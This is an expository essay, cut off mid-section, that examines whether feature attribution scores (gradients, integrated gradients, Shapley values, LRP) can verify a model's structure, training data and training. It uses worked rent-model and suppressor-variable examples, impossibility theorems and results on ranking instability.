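# Can feature attribution verify a model's structure, data and training?

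## Attribution scores and the three properties to be checked

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output by giving each feature of the input a score for its contribution to that output. Features are the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. For images, people usually display the scores as a coloured overlay, called an attribution map, heatmap or saliency map. The model itself is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure fits to a set of examples.

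Many people have hoped to use attribution scores to check whether a model has the right structure, whether its training data is sufficient and whether its training went right. How well the scores can do this depends first on how they are defined, and the main definitions are short enough to work through by hand.

### Three formulas and one small model

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with *d* features and returns *d* importance scores. These scores are local, meaning that they belong to one input. Global methods give each feature a single score for the whole model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that predicts outcomes in critical care. A global method gives age the same score for every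 patient, while a local method gives it a different score for each patient.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the problem is underdetermined. There are *d* unknown scores and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores add up to the prediction. Every method therefore needs a further assumption to choose one.

Take a model that predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in hundreds of euros, from the number of rooms $x_1$ and the distance from the city centre in kilometres $x_2$:

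$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$$

For a four-room flat 1 km out, the output is 15, or 1,500 euros. Suppose the average flat in the data has three rooms and is 3 km out, which gives an output of 8.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here the gradient is (3, −2) for every flat. In a linear model the gradient equals the weights, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note for a similar two-feature function in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It is a rate of change and does not divide the 1,500 euros among the features. It can also miss an effect. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the only feature gets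 a score of zero.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

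The flattening function has an average slope of one half between 0 and 2, which gives the correct score of 1. For the flat, a baseline of zero rooms and zero kilometres gives scores of 3 × 4 = 12 for rooms and −2 × 1 = −2 for distance. These add up to 10, the difference between the output for the flat (15) and the output at the baseline (5). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

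A flat with no rooms is an odd baseline. If we use the average flat instead, rooms get 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 and distance gets −2 × (1 − 3) = 4. The score for distance changes from negative to positive because 1 km is farther than the original baseline of zero but closer than the average of 3 km.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of the idea for models and gave it the name under which it became popular, SHAP. The features are the players, and for each set *S* of features one needs a value *v*(*S*), the expected output given only the features in *S*. With *N* for the set of all *d* features, the score of feature *i* is

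$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the amount feature *i* adds to the set, and the weights turn the sum into an average over all the orders in which the features could join. If absent features take their average values, *v* is 8 with no features, 11 with rooms alone, 12 with distance alone and 15 with both. Rooms add 3 and distance adds 4, whichever joins first. For any linear model, the sum reduces to the feature's weight in the model times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives this formula for what it calls the interventional version.

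That version ignores correlation between features. Suppose larger flats tend to be further out, with each extra room adding half a kilometre to the expected distance and each extra kilometre adding half a room to the expected number of rooms. The expected distance for a four-room flat is then 3.5 km, and *v* for rooms alone drops to 10. The expected number of rooms at 1 km is two, and *v* for distance alone drops to 9. Rooms now add 2 if included first and 6 if included last, while distance adds 1 or 5. The averages are 4 for rooms and 3 for distance, so the two features have swapped scores although neither the model nor the flat has changed.

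| Method | Rooms | Distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | no fixed meaning |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 12 | −2 | 10 = 15 − 5 |
| Integrated gradients, average flat as baseline | 3 | 4 | 7 = 15 − 8 |
| Shapley, correlation ignored | 3 | 4 | 7 = 15 − 8 |
| Shapley, correlation included | 4 | 3 | 7 = 15 − 8 |

None of these rows is a mistake, but even specialists can lose track of the reference point. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models uses the model's constant term, here 5, as the starting value. That gives 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, which is three less than the prediction. The starting value has to be 8, the output for the average flat. Their formula is correct only when the features' average contributions sum to zero.

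When features interact, different methods can give different scores even with the same baseline. In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give *x*₁ all the credit because it is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because neither feature raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

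Researchers have tried to settle such choices with axioms, properties that any good method should have. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy their three axioms once the value function is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that integrated gradients is the only path-based method that treats symmetric features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply four replacements. Two methods can each be the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so uniqueness alone gives little reason to choose one over the other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every feature attribution method makes assumptions, and that studies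 should report the baseline, value function and other choices along with the scores.

Four more methods recur in the literature:

- LIME perturbs the input many times, fits a simple linear model to the outputs that result, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.
- Grad-CAM takes the coarse grids of responses in the last convolutional layer of an image network, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part.
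- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass crosses a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer, under rules that preserve the total, until it reaches the input.

Researchers disagree about whether LRP satisfies implementation invariance, the axiom that attributions should be identical for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that attribution methods should satisfy it, and they give a counterexample to show that LRP does not. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as satisfying it, at least for certain architectures. A counterexample is stronger evidence than a table entry, so relying on the property for LRP would be unwise without a proof for the network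 in question.

### What verifying requires

Verifying a property means using a test with known error rates to decide whether a stated requirement holds. The requirement must be set before the test and be specific enough that a model could fail it, such as "the rent prediction must never rise with distance" rather than "the model should make sense." The test can still reject a sound model (a false alarm, or Type I error) or accept a defective one (a miss, or Type II error).

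An inspector needs to know both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to judge how likely a flagged model is to be defective. Suppose an inspector using attribution maps flags 90 of 100 models with a planted defect and 20 of 100 sound ones. The miss rate is 10 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent. If only one model in twenty is defective, the inspector would flag 45 defective models and 190 sound ones out of a thousand, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

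Measuring them requires cases with a known answer. Researchers can plant defects or generate artificial data in which the important features are known by construction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does the latter, defining importance through interventions on the input. Haufe and colleagues want the whole field to start with users' needs, then set formal requirements, and only then develop methods and tests. They warn against using human judgement as the sole standard, because it also produces errors of both types. For example, an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has picked up a real pattern that nobody knew about.

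Most existing evaluations measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. They usually remove or obscure the features with the highest scores and check whether the model's performance drops. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an image with altered pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and performance may drop for that reason alone. Other tests compare two attribution maps, for example from before and after the model's weights are scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues make this comparison using, among other measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. Two maps with similar outlines can therefore have a high SSIM even if they rank the features differently.

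### Structure, data and training

Model structure covers the model's architecture and the form of the function it computes, including how features interact. The rent model has a structural defect if distance lowers rent more for large flats than for small ones. A weighted sum of rooms and distance has no term for that interaction, and no amount of data or training will add one.

Data sufficiency means that the training data is large and varied enough for the intended use. If the landlord association that built the rent model collected data only on flats within 5 km of the centre and now wants predictions for the whole region, the data is insufficient, however many flats it covers. Even a large dataset may have wrong labels or contain a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the training set but has no real connection to the task.

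Training correctness means that the training procedure ran as intended and produced the weights it should have. One example of a defect is a layer that still holds its random starting weights because a file failed to load. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) classifies such weights as contamination of the model, and wrong labels and spurious artefacts as contamination of the data. It also has a category for faults in the test inputs, such as preprocessing that differs from that used in training. These faults can spoil a model's predictions even if the model has all three properties.

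The defects are independent of one another and need different repairs, but any of them can cause a bad prediction. A tool that could tell them apart would therefore be valuable.

### Attribution to features, to training data and to components

Besides feature attribution, the word "attribution" covers two other techniques. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare all three in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input while the trained model stays fixed. Data attribution scores training examples for their effect on an output. Component attribution scores internal parts of the model, such as neurons, attention heads or layers.

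The most direct form of data attribution is to delete one training example, retrain the model and record how the output changes. This requires a new training run for every example, so researchers often use influence functions, which estimate the change from derivatives without retraining. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a test by Koh and Liang, who flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples and showed that influence functions can help to find the mislabelled examples. For component attribution, a researcher disturbs a neuron or a layer and measures the effect on the output.

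Zhang and colleagues stress how much the three kinds of attribution have in common. Shapley values, for instance, can treat features, training examples or neurons as the players. For verification, the differences matter more. A feature score for the four-room flat attributes the prediction to rooms and distance, with the weights held fixed. The training examples enter the formula only through the weights they helped produce.

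### Why people expected attribution to serve as a check

The expectation comes, reasonably enough, from work with linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people who use these models regularly debug a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives 12 and −2 for the flat. Attribution was meant to make deep networks as easy to debug. Adebayo and colleagues record hopes that explanations would help practitioners to debug models, reveal bias and satisfy regulators. Some of this has carried over into practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports a survey in which 53.5 per cent of respondents selected debugging and model improvement, and 41.9 per cent said that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. These percentages are rough, as they are consistent with a sample of only 43 people.

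Haufe and colleagues list three purposes that people claim for attribution. Two of them, scientific discovery and finding targets for intervention, do not involve checking models. The third, diagnosing and correcting models and data, covers what others call model validation and data validation. In one of their examples, a radiologist trusts a cancer prediction because the attribution map highlights the tissue that she herself finds suspicious. She might have dismissed the model if the map had highlighted tissue with no known link to cancer. In another, an auditor checks the scores for gender or race to make sure that neither affects a decision. In a third, a developer finds high scores on a watermark and concludes that the training images contain a shortcut.

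In each case, someone compares a map with what they already know and draws a conclusion about the model or its data. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the "implicit promise" behind this, which is that seeing which features a model attends to will help people understand how it decides. The paper breaks this promise into two conditions, that the scores reflect the model's reasoning and that people understand the model better because of them.

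The pattern also depends on a shared account of what the highlighted region is. Each score applies to a pixel or a table column, while the radiologist thinks in terms of tissue and disease. Several proposals would connect the two with an ontology, a formal description of a domain's concepts and their relations that software can reason over. Given that pneumonia is a lung disease and that lung diseases affect the lungs, a program can infer that pneumonia affects the lungs. Many ontologies use a description logic, a formal language designed for such inferences. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a patient, a scan and a diagnosis, and is often organised by an ontology.

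Haufe and colleagues doubt that current methods serve any of the purposes on their list, mainly because of suppressor variables. A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the target but still improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. This objection may be decisive for some of the checks on structure, data and training but not others, because each check requires a different conclusion from the same scores. For each check, the question is whether a person or a program could use the attribution scores, and whatever knowledge can be attached to them, to decide that the requirement holds, and how often that decision would be wrong.

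## What follows from an attribution score

A nonzero score from integrated gradients, or from the version of Shapley values that doesn't account for correlation, shows that the model's formula depends on the feature somewhere. Both methods give a score of exactly zero to any feature the formula doesn't use. An auditor who requires that the formula not use gender could reject every model with a nonzero score for gender without wrongly rejecting any, rounding errors aside. A score of zero doesn't show that the formula leaves the feature out, because a feature can raise the output over part of its range and lower it over another part, and the two effects can cancel.

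Most uses of attribution require conclusions that don't follow from the scores alone. For example, a radiologist with a heatmap wants to know whether the highlighted tissue is related to cancer, and a loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval. The scores are insufficient for different reasons in these two cases.

### A high score for a feature unrelated to the target

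Haufe and colleagues demonstrate the radiologist's problem with two features and a target *y* that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In what they call Example A, the first feature is the target plus noise and the second is noise alone:

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

Suppose both noise terms are standard normal with correlation 0.8. The second feature, $x_2$, is independent of *y*, so it can't predict *y* on its own. But it measures the noise in the first feature fairly well, so a model can use it to subtract some of that noise, much as a sound engineer can remove hum from a recording with a second microphone that picks up only the hum. This makes $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

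Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best linear classifier for this problem. It predicts 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive, with

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

where *c* is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. Here α is 1/√1.64, so the weights are about 0.78 and −0.62.

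A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right unless the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which gives an accuracy of about 84 per cent. Subtracting 0.8$x_2$ cuts the variance of the noise from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and so its standard deviation to 0.6, which raises accuracy to about 95 per cent. A classifier that used only $x_2$ would do no better than chance.

In one case, *y* is 1 and both noise terms are −1.5, so the features are −0.5 and −1.5. The first feature alone would give the wrong class, but the classifier's output is 0.55, which is positive and therefore correct. The scores for this case are as follows.

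| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.78 | −0.62 | no fixed meaning |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.39 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Shapley, correlation ignored | −0.39 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Shapley, correlation included | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

In the last three rows, the feature with no connection to the target gets the highest score. Including the correlation reduces that score, but not to zero. On its own, $x_2$ leaves the expected output unchanged, since a low $x_2$ also makes a low $x_1$ likely and the two effects cancel. Adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ moves the output from −0.37 to 0.55. The Shapley formula averages these two contributions, 0 and 0.92, to get 0.46.

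Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the *statistical association property* if a non-zero score always indicates an association between the feature and the target. They argue that diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions all require this property. None of the methods in the table has it. They also list LIME, LRP, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations (small changes to the input that would change the output) as lacking it.

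No method that uses only the model and the input could have this property and still be useful. If the noise in the two features were independent and $x_2$ tended to be lower when *y* is 1, weights of 0.78 and −0.62 could also be optimal, but $x_2$ would then be real evidence about the target. The formula is the same in both situations, so the scores are too, and telling the situations apart requires the data.

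Simulations show the same problem in methods that do more than read off weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that SHAP, LRP and permutation importance, among others, assigned importance to suppressors. It adds that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies by field.

Suppressors are easy to imagine in real data. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might see its high score and wrongly reject the model. In images, lighting or weather can be suppressors.

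Their second example, Example B, has awkward consequences for fairness audits. Here $x_1 = y - x_2$, with $x_2$ again independent of *y*, and the model $x_1 + x_2$ recovers the target perfectly. Suppose *y* is an applicant's ability, $x_1$ is a test result and $x_2$ is the number of points by which the test understates the ability of the applicant's group. The perfect model adds those points back, and its output is independent of the group. If an auditor saw the group variable's high score and had the variable removed, the remaining model would rely on the biased test alone. The score shows that the formula uses the group, but whether that is a defect depends on whether the requirement concerns the formula or the distribution of its outputs.

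Requiring the association property can be questioned. Suppose *y* is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses comes up heads. Neither toss alone is associated with *y*, but together they determine it, so any method with the property must give both a score of zero. Counting a feature as important if it is associated with the target once the other features are known would fix this, but it would also readmit suppressors such as $x_2$, which becomes associated with *y* once $x_1$ is known. Wilming and colleagues call their definition of importance tentative, which seems right. The definition suits the radiologist's question better than it suits a search for unknown interactions between genes.

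The table shows that the problem remains with Shapley values that include correlation, the best-known attempt to take the dependence between features into account. With these values, a nonzero score also no longer shows that the model uses the feature. Suppose the rent model ignored distance and predicted three times the number of rooms. With the correlations assumed earlier, a flat 1 km from the centre is expected to have two rooms instead of the average three. Learning the distance therefore lowers the expected output by 3 if distance is added first and by nothing if it is added last. Distance gets the average of the two, −1.5, although the formula never uses it.

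The linear activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, does better on Example A. For $x_2$ this is 0.78 × 0.8 − 0.62 × 1, which is exactly zero with unrounded values. The pattern applies to linear models and gives one score per feature for the whole model, so it cannot explain individual predictions. It also does not show that the classifier would lose 11 percentage points of accuracy without $x_2$. To learn only whether a feature is associated with the target, one can run an ordinary statistical test on the data, which has known error rates and needs no model.

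### Why deletion tests reward the same mistake

Wilming and colleagues apply the usual deletion test of faithfulness to Example A. They delete a feature by setting its weight to zero, and measure performance by the average squared difference between the target and the output. For the suppressor, the error rises by

$$\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$$

which is 0.39 here. For the informative feature it rises by 1.12. The formula for the suppressor contains only the weights and the noise, so the test will credit $x_2$ with some importance whenever the noise terms are correlated, even though $x_2$ carries no information about the target.

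Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the examples, gives the suppressor 0.78 and the informative feature 2.34. Shuffling the suppressor harms the model more than deleting it, because the model still subtracts a noise measurement, which now belongs to a different example. Accuracy falls from 95 per cent to about 78 per cent, below the 84 per cent that $x_1$ achieves by itself.

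An attribution method that gives $x_2$ a high score will therefore do well on a deletion test, while the linear activation pattern, which gives it zero, will do badly. Wilming and colleagues observe that such tests are themselves attribution methods, since each uses an algorithm to assign importance to features. Using such a test to evaluate an attribution method measures how well the two agree.

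Deletion tests have some value, because the classifier gets worse without $x_2$ and an explanation of what it computes should reflect that. But a good result on a deletion test is not evidence that the highlighted features are medically or legally relevant.

### Scores and the direction of change

The loan applicant wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed a little. Suppressors don't complicate this question, because it is about the model alone. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from a large group of methods need not help answer it at all.

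The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The user in the theorem sees the scores for one input and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when a feature moves by up to δ in either direction. One hypothesis might be that the output falls as the feature increases, and the other that it rises. The user may apply any rule to the scores, including one that involves tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst performance over all the models that the class contains. Their result is

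$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity is the probability of passing a sound model and sensitivity is the probability of catching a defective one. Put differently, the worst-case false-alarm rate and the worst-case miss rate add up to at least 100 per cent. An inspector who never looked at the model and flagged 30 per cent of cases at random would get exactly 100 per cent, with 30 per cent false alarms and 70 per cent misses.

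The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in which the user wants to know the behaviour, while remaining within the range of the feature. A black image or the average of the training data will normally satisfy this.
- The class of models must be rich enough to include functions that follow any behaviour under consideration near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Networks of ReLU units of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models cannot, and for them the theorem does not hold.

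The proof constructs two models that have the same scores but differ in the behaviour at issue. The rent model can illustrate this with the requirement that predicted rent must never rise with distance from the centre. The original model, $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$, meets this requirement. A second model treats rooms the same way but breaks the requirement, because its predicted rent rises by 200 euros per kilometre up to 1.5 km from the centre and then falls by about 333 euros per kilometre. Its starting level is set so that the four-room flat at 1 km still gets 1,500 euros, and the average flat, at 3 km, then still gets 800 euros. With the average flat as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values that ignore correlation give rooms a score of 3 and distance a score of 4 in both models.

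The new model breaks the requirement at the flat under inspection. A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish this defective model from the sound one, so it flags both with the same probability *p*. Its false-alarm rate is *p* and its miss rate is 1 − *p*.

The general construction works in the same way. A feature's score depends on the function's average over the baseline as well as its behaviour near the input. Changing the function only further from the input can therefore give the feature any score, so two models can behave identically near the input and have different scores.

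A positive attribution score does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The conclusion may be correct, but the Shapley values do not guarantee it.

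One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models are not built to deceive anyone. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this in two ways. First, they calculate average performance for a family of very simple models. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at *x* = 1, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. Completeness fixes the score at 0.25*a* − 1, while the slope is 2*a* − 1. The two have opposite signs whenever *a* lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. Their general result for models of this kind is an error rate between 25 and 50 per cent, but as stated it omits a condition on the baseline's mean. A baseline close to the input can give a much lower rate. If the baseline consists of the single point 0.9, the error rate is below 1 per cent.

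The other answer comes from experiments in which researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each feature they tested, they found the network's true behaviour by varying the feature's value over a small range and recording the output. They then checked whether they could tell from the scores which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, such as gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

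The results for tables count more against feature attribution than the results for images, because the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people who read heatmaps look at regions. A method could fail on individual pixels and still pick out a region that matters.

The theorem also applies only to the scores for a single input. Plotting the distance score at many distances would show that the altered model's predicted rent rises and then falls with distance, because in a sum of one-feature functions each score equals the feature's own function minus a constant. But this is an indirect way of running the model on many inputs and checking its outputs.

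### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on more inputs. For the rent model, one extra query is enough to expose the defect at this flat. At 1.1 km, the original model predicts 1,480 euros and the altered one predicts 1,520.

The gradient works like a query with a very small step, and here it gives −2 for the original model and 2 for the altered one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine a model's sensitivity within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. But a model can be flat at the input and climb steeply a short distance away, so a user who sees only the gradient cannot know how small the neighbourhood must be.

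They also give a guarantee for random queries. Suppose the user wants to know whether moving a feature within a range of width δ can change the output by ε or more, and suppose no model in the class can change by more than *L* units of output per unit of the feature. The limit on the slope means that an effect of size ε cannot hide in an arbitrarily narrow spike. It has to spread over a stretch about 2ε/*L* wide, so a random query hits it with probability 2ε/(*L*δ). After *n* queries, the probability of having detected the effect is

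$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40 per cent chance of detection, and five queries raise that to 92 per cent. A model that ignores the feature is never flagged, because changing the feature does not change its output. Verification requires known error rates like these, which attribution scores do not provide.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90 per cent of sensitive models. The method is therefore impractical for a whole image without some idea of which pixels to test. Attribution may help to identify those pixels, and queries can then determine whether the model is sensitive to them. The guarantee also depends on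 knowing *L*, and a useful bound on it may be hard to find for a large network.

Queries have the same limitation as deletion tests. In Example A, they would correctly show that the classifier responds to $x_2$, but not that $x_2$ is unrelated to the target.

### Ranking features that are correlated

Many reports drop the scores and keep only their order, for instance in a list of the factors that matter most for a loan decision. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, claim that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if some of the features are collinear, that is, strongly correlated. They define the three terms as follows:

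- A ranking is faithful to a model if it follows the order of the scores in that model.
- It is stable if it remains the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with the completeness of scores that add up to the output.

Suppose the landlord association adds walking time to the centre as a feature, which tracks distance almost perfectly. Two training runs might produce models with nearly identical predictions, even though one puts most of the weight on distance and the other on walking time. Caraker and colleagues say that a class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in a correlated group, two models in the class rank them in opposite orders.

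The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say distance. If the ranking is stable, it puts distance first for both models. But one of the models has a higher score for walking time, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

The theorem follows almost trivially from the Rashomon property, since no single list can match two lists that disagree. The important question is whether training on collinear data produces models whose lists disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does if the two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs of any trained model gives a new model that predicts equally well, but with the two features' scores exchanged. If training involves chance and doesn't favor either feature, and exact ties never occur, each feature should come first half the time.

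This argument requires much more than correlation, as the preprint's own experiments show. In Lending Club loan data, borrowers' age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98 and similar scores, swapped order in 48 per cent of comparisons. The theorem would be easier to apply if its title referred to collinear features of nearly equal importance.

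It is unclear how close two correlated features' true coefficients must be for their order to be unstable. For a correlation of 0.9 and a coefficient difference of 0.2, one table in the preprint shows the order flipping 48 per cent of the time and another shows it never flipping. There are other reasons for caution. Caraker and colleagues found that 52 of 77 public datasets had at least one correlated pair whose order was unstable across 20 training runs, but their introduction presents this as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, which the survey did not measure. They also say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although integrated gradients and SHAP have both.

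Unusually, the preprint's proofs have passed a check in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Caraker and colleagues report 305 theorems, 16 axioms and no missing steps. AI agents wrote most of the proofs in a single session, but this matters little for their validity because Lean checks every proof in the same way. A person still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the English text.

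The main theorem uses none of the 16 axioms. It takes the Rashomon property as a hypothesis, so Lean has checked the short step from that property to the contradiction. The argument that real training procedures have the property is less secure, because it relies on exact ties having zero probability, and Caraker and colleagues call their argument for this informal.

The numerical results depend more heavily on axioms. For gradient boosting, a method that builds a sequence of small decision trees, they derive a formula for how far one of two interchangeable features will dominate the other:

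$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation. The derivation takes as axioms that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that these numbers follow a particular formula. Lean can confirm that the ratio follows from the axioms but cannot tell whether real trees obey them. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.26, while the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Caraker and colleagues accordingly describe their numerical bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

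Modelling the dependence between features does not solve this problem in general either. They extend the theorem to conditional Shapley values, which account for correlation, for features that have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. If the features are interchangeable, no value function can favour one of them in every model. Their experiments on this point are weaker than the theorem because, as they acknowledge, the SHAP software setting they used does not compute conditional Shapley values exactly.

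One proposed solution gives up completeness by reporting a tie where the order of two features is uncertain. It ranks features by their absolute SHAP values, averaged across several trained models. In simulations with 25 models, this reduced the share of feature pairs whose order flipped from 16–19 per cent to 3–4 per cent.

Which of the three properties a verifier needs depends on the task. An inspector judging one deployed model needs faithfulness to that model, even if another training run might have produced a different ranking. An average over 25 models could hide a defect in the deployed one. Stability is essential when the conclusion is about the data or the world, for example that income matters more than debt for repayment. Caraker and colleagues blur this distinction when they compare a SHAP-based fairness audit to a coin flip. If two training runs lead to opposite audit results,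 the two models may rely on different features, and both audits may be correct.

### Agreement across methods

Someone who distrusts any single method may run several and accept whatever they agree on. Schuster and Boge (2025) defend a version of this approach in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, drawing on the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". If several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. They call this agreement explanatory robustness.

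They recognise that all the methods may agree and still be wrong, so they add a requirement they call explanation method robustness. A method's agreement with others counts as evidence only if that method gives consistent explanations of distinct but relevantly related cases.

Levins's remark applies only to independent methods, and attribution methods often aren't independent. According to Haufe and colleagues, the scores from gradients, LRP and several related techniques all reduce to the weights when the model is linear. In Example A, integrated gradients match Shapley values that ignore correlation to the last decimal, and LIME and permutation importance also assign importance to the suppressor. The same problem arises for the direction of change in the two rent models, where two methods agree on scores of 3 and 4 for both the sound model and the defective one.

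Checking that a method gives consistent scores across retrained models would not filter out these cases. The best classifier in Example A is unique up to scale, so careful retraining on plenty of data would give $x_2$ about the same score every time. Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret because, as in the rent model, methods can disagree without any being mistaken. Before an inspector could use agreement as a test, someone would have to measure how often agreeing methods are wrong on models with known defects.

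Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods fail in different ways. An inspector could therefore compare the attribution score with a direct query of the model and a statistical test of the feature against the target, since these three have different weaknesses. For $x_2$ in Example A, the score is high, the query confirms that the output depends on the feature, and the statistical test finds no association with the target. This combination suggests that the feature is a suppressor or matters only through an interaction. A watermark that had become a shortcut would also get a high score and affect the output, but the statistical test would find that it was associated with the target in the training data.

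## Checking model structure

A model's structure can be wrong in two ways. Its architecture may be unable to represent what the task requires, or training may produce a function of the wrong form even though the architecture allows the right one. If distance lowers rents more for large flats, the rent model has the wrong architecture because it can't represent that interaction. A large neural network could represent it but might still fail to learn it.

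### Different networks with identical scores

A network with a single weight of 1 computes the function $f(x) = x$. So does a network with a hidden layer of two ReLU units that computes

$$\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x)$$

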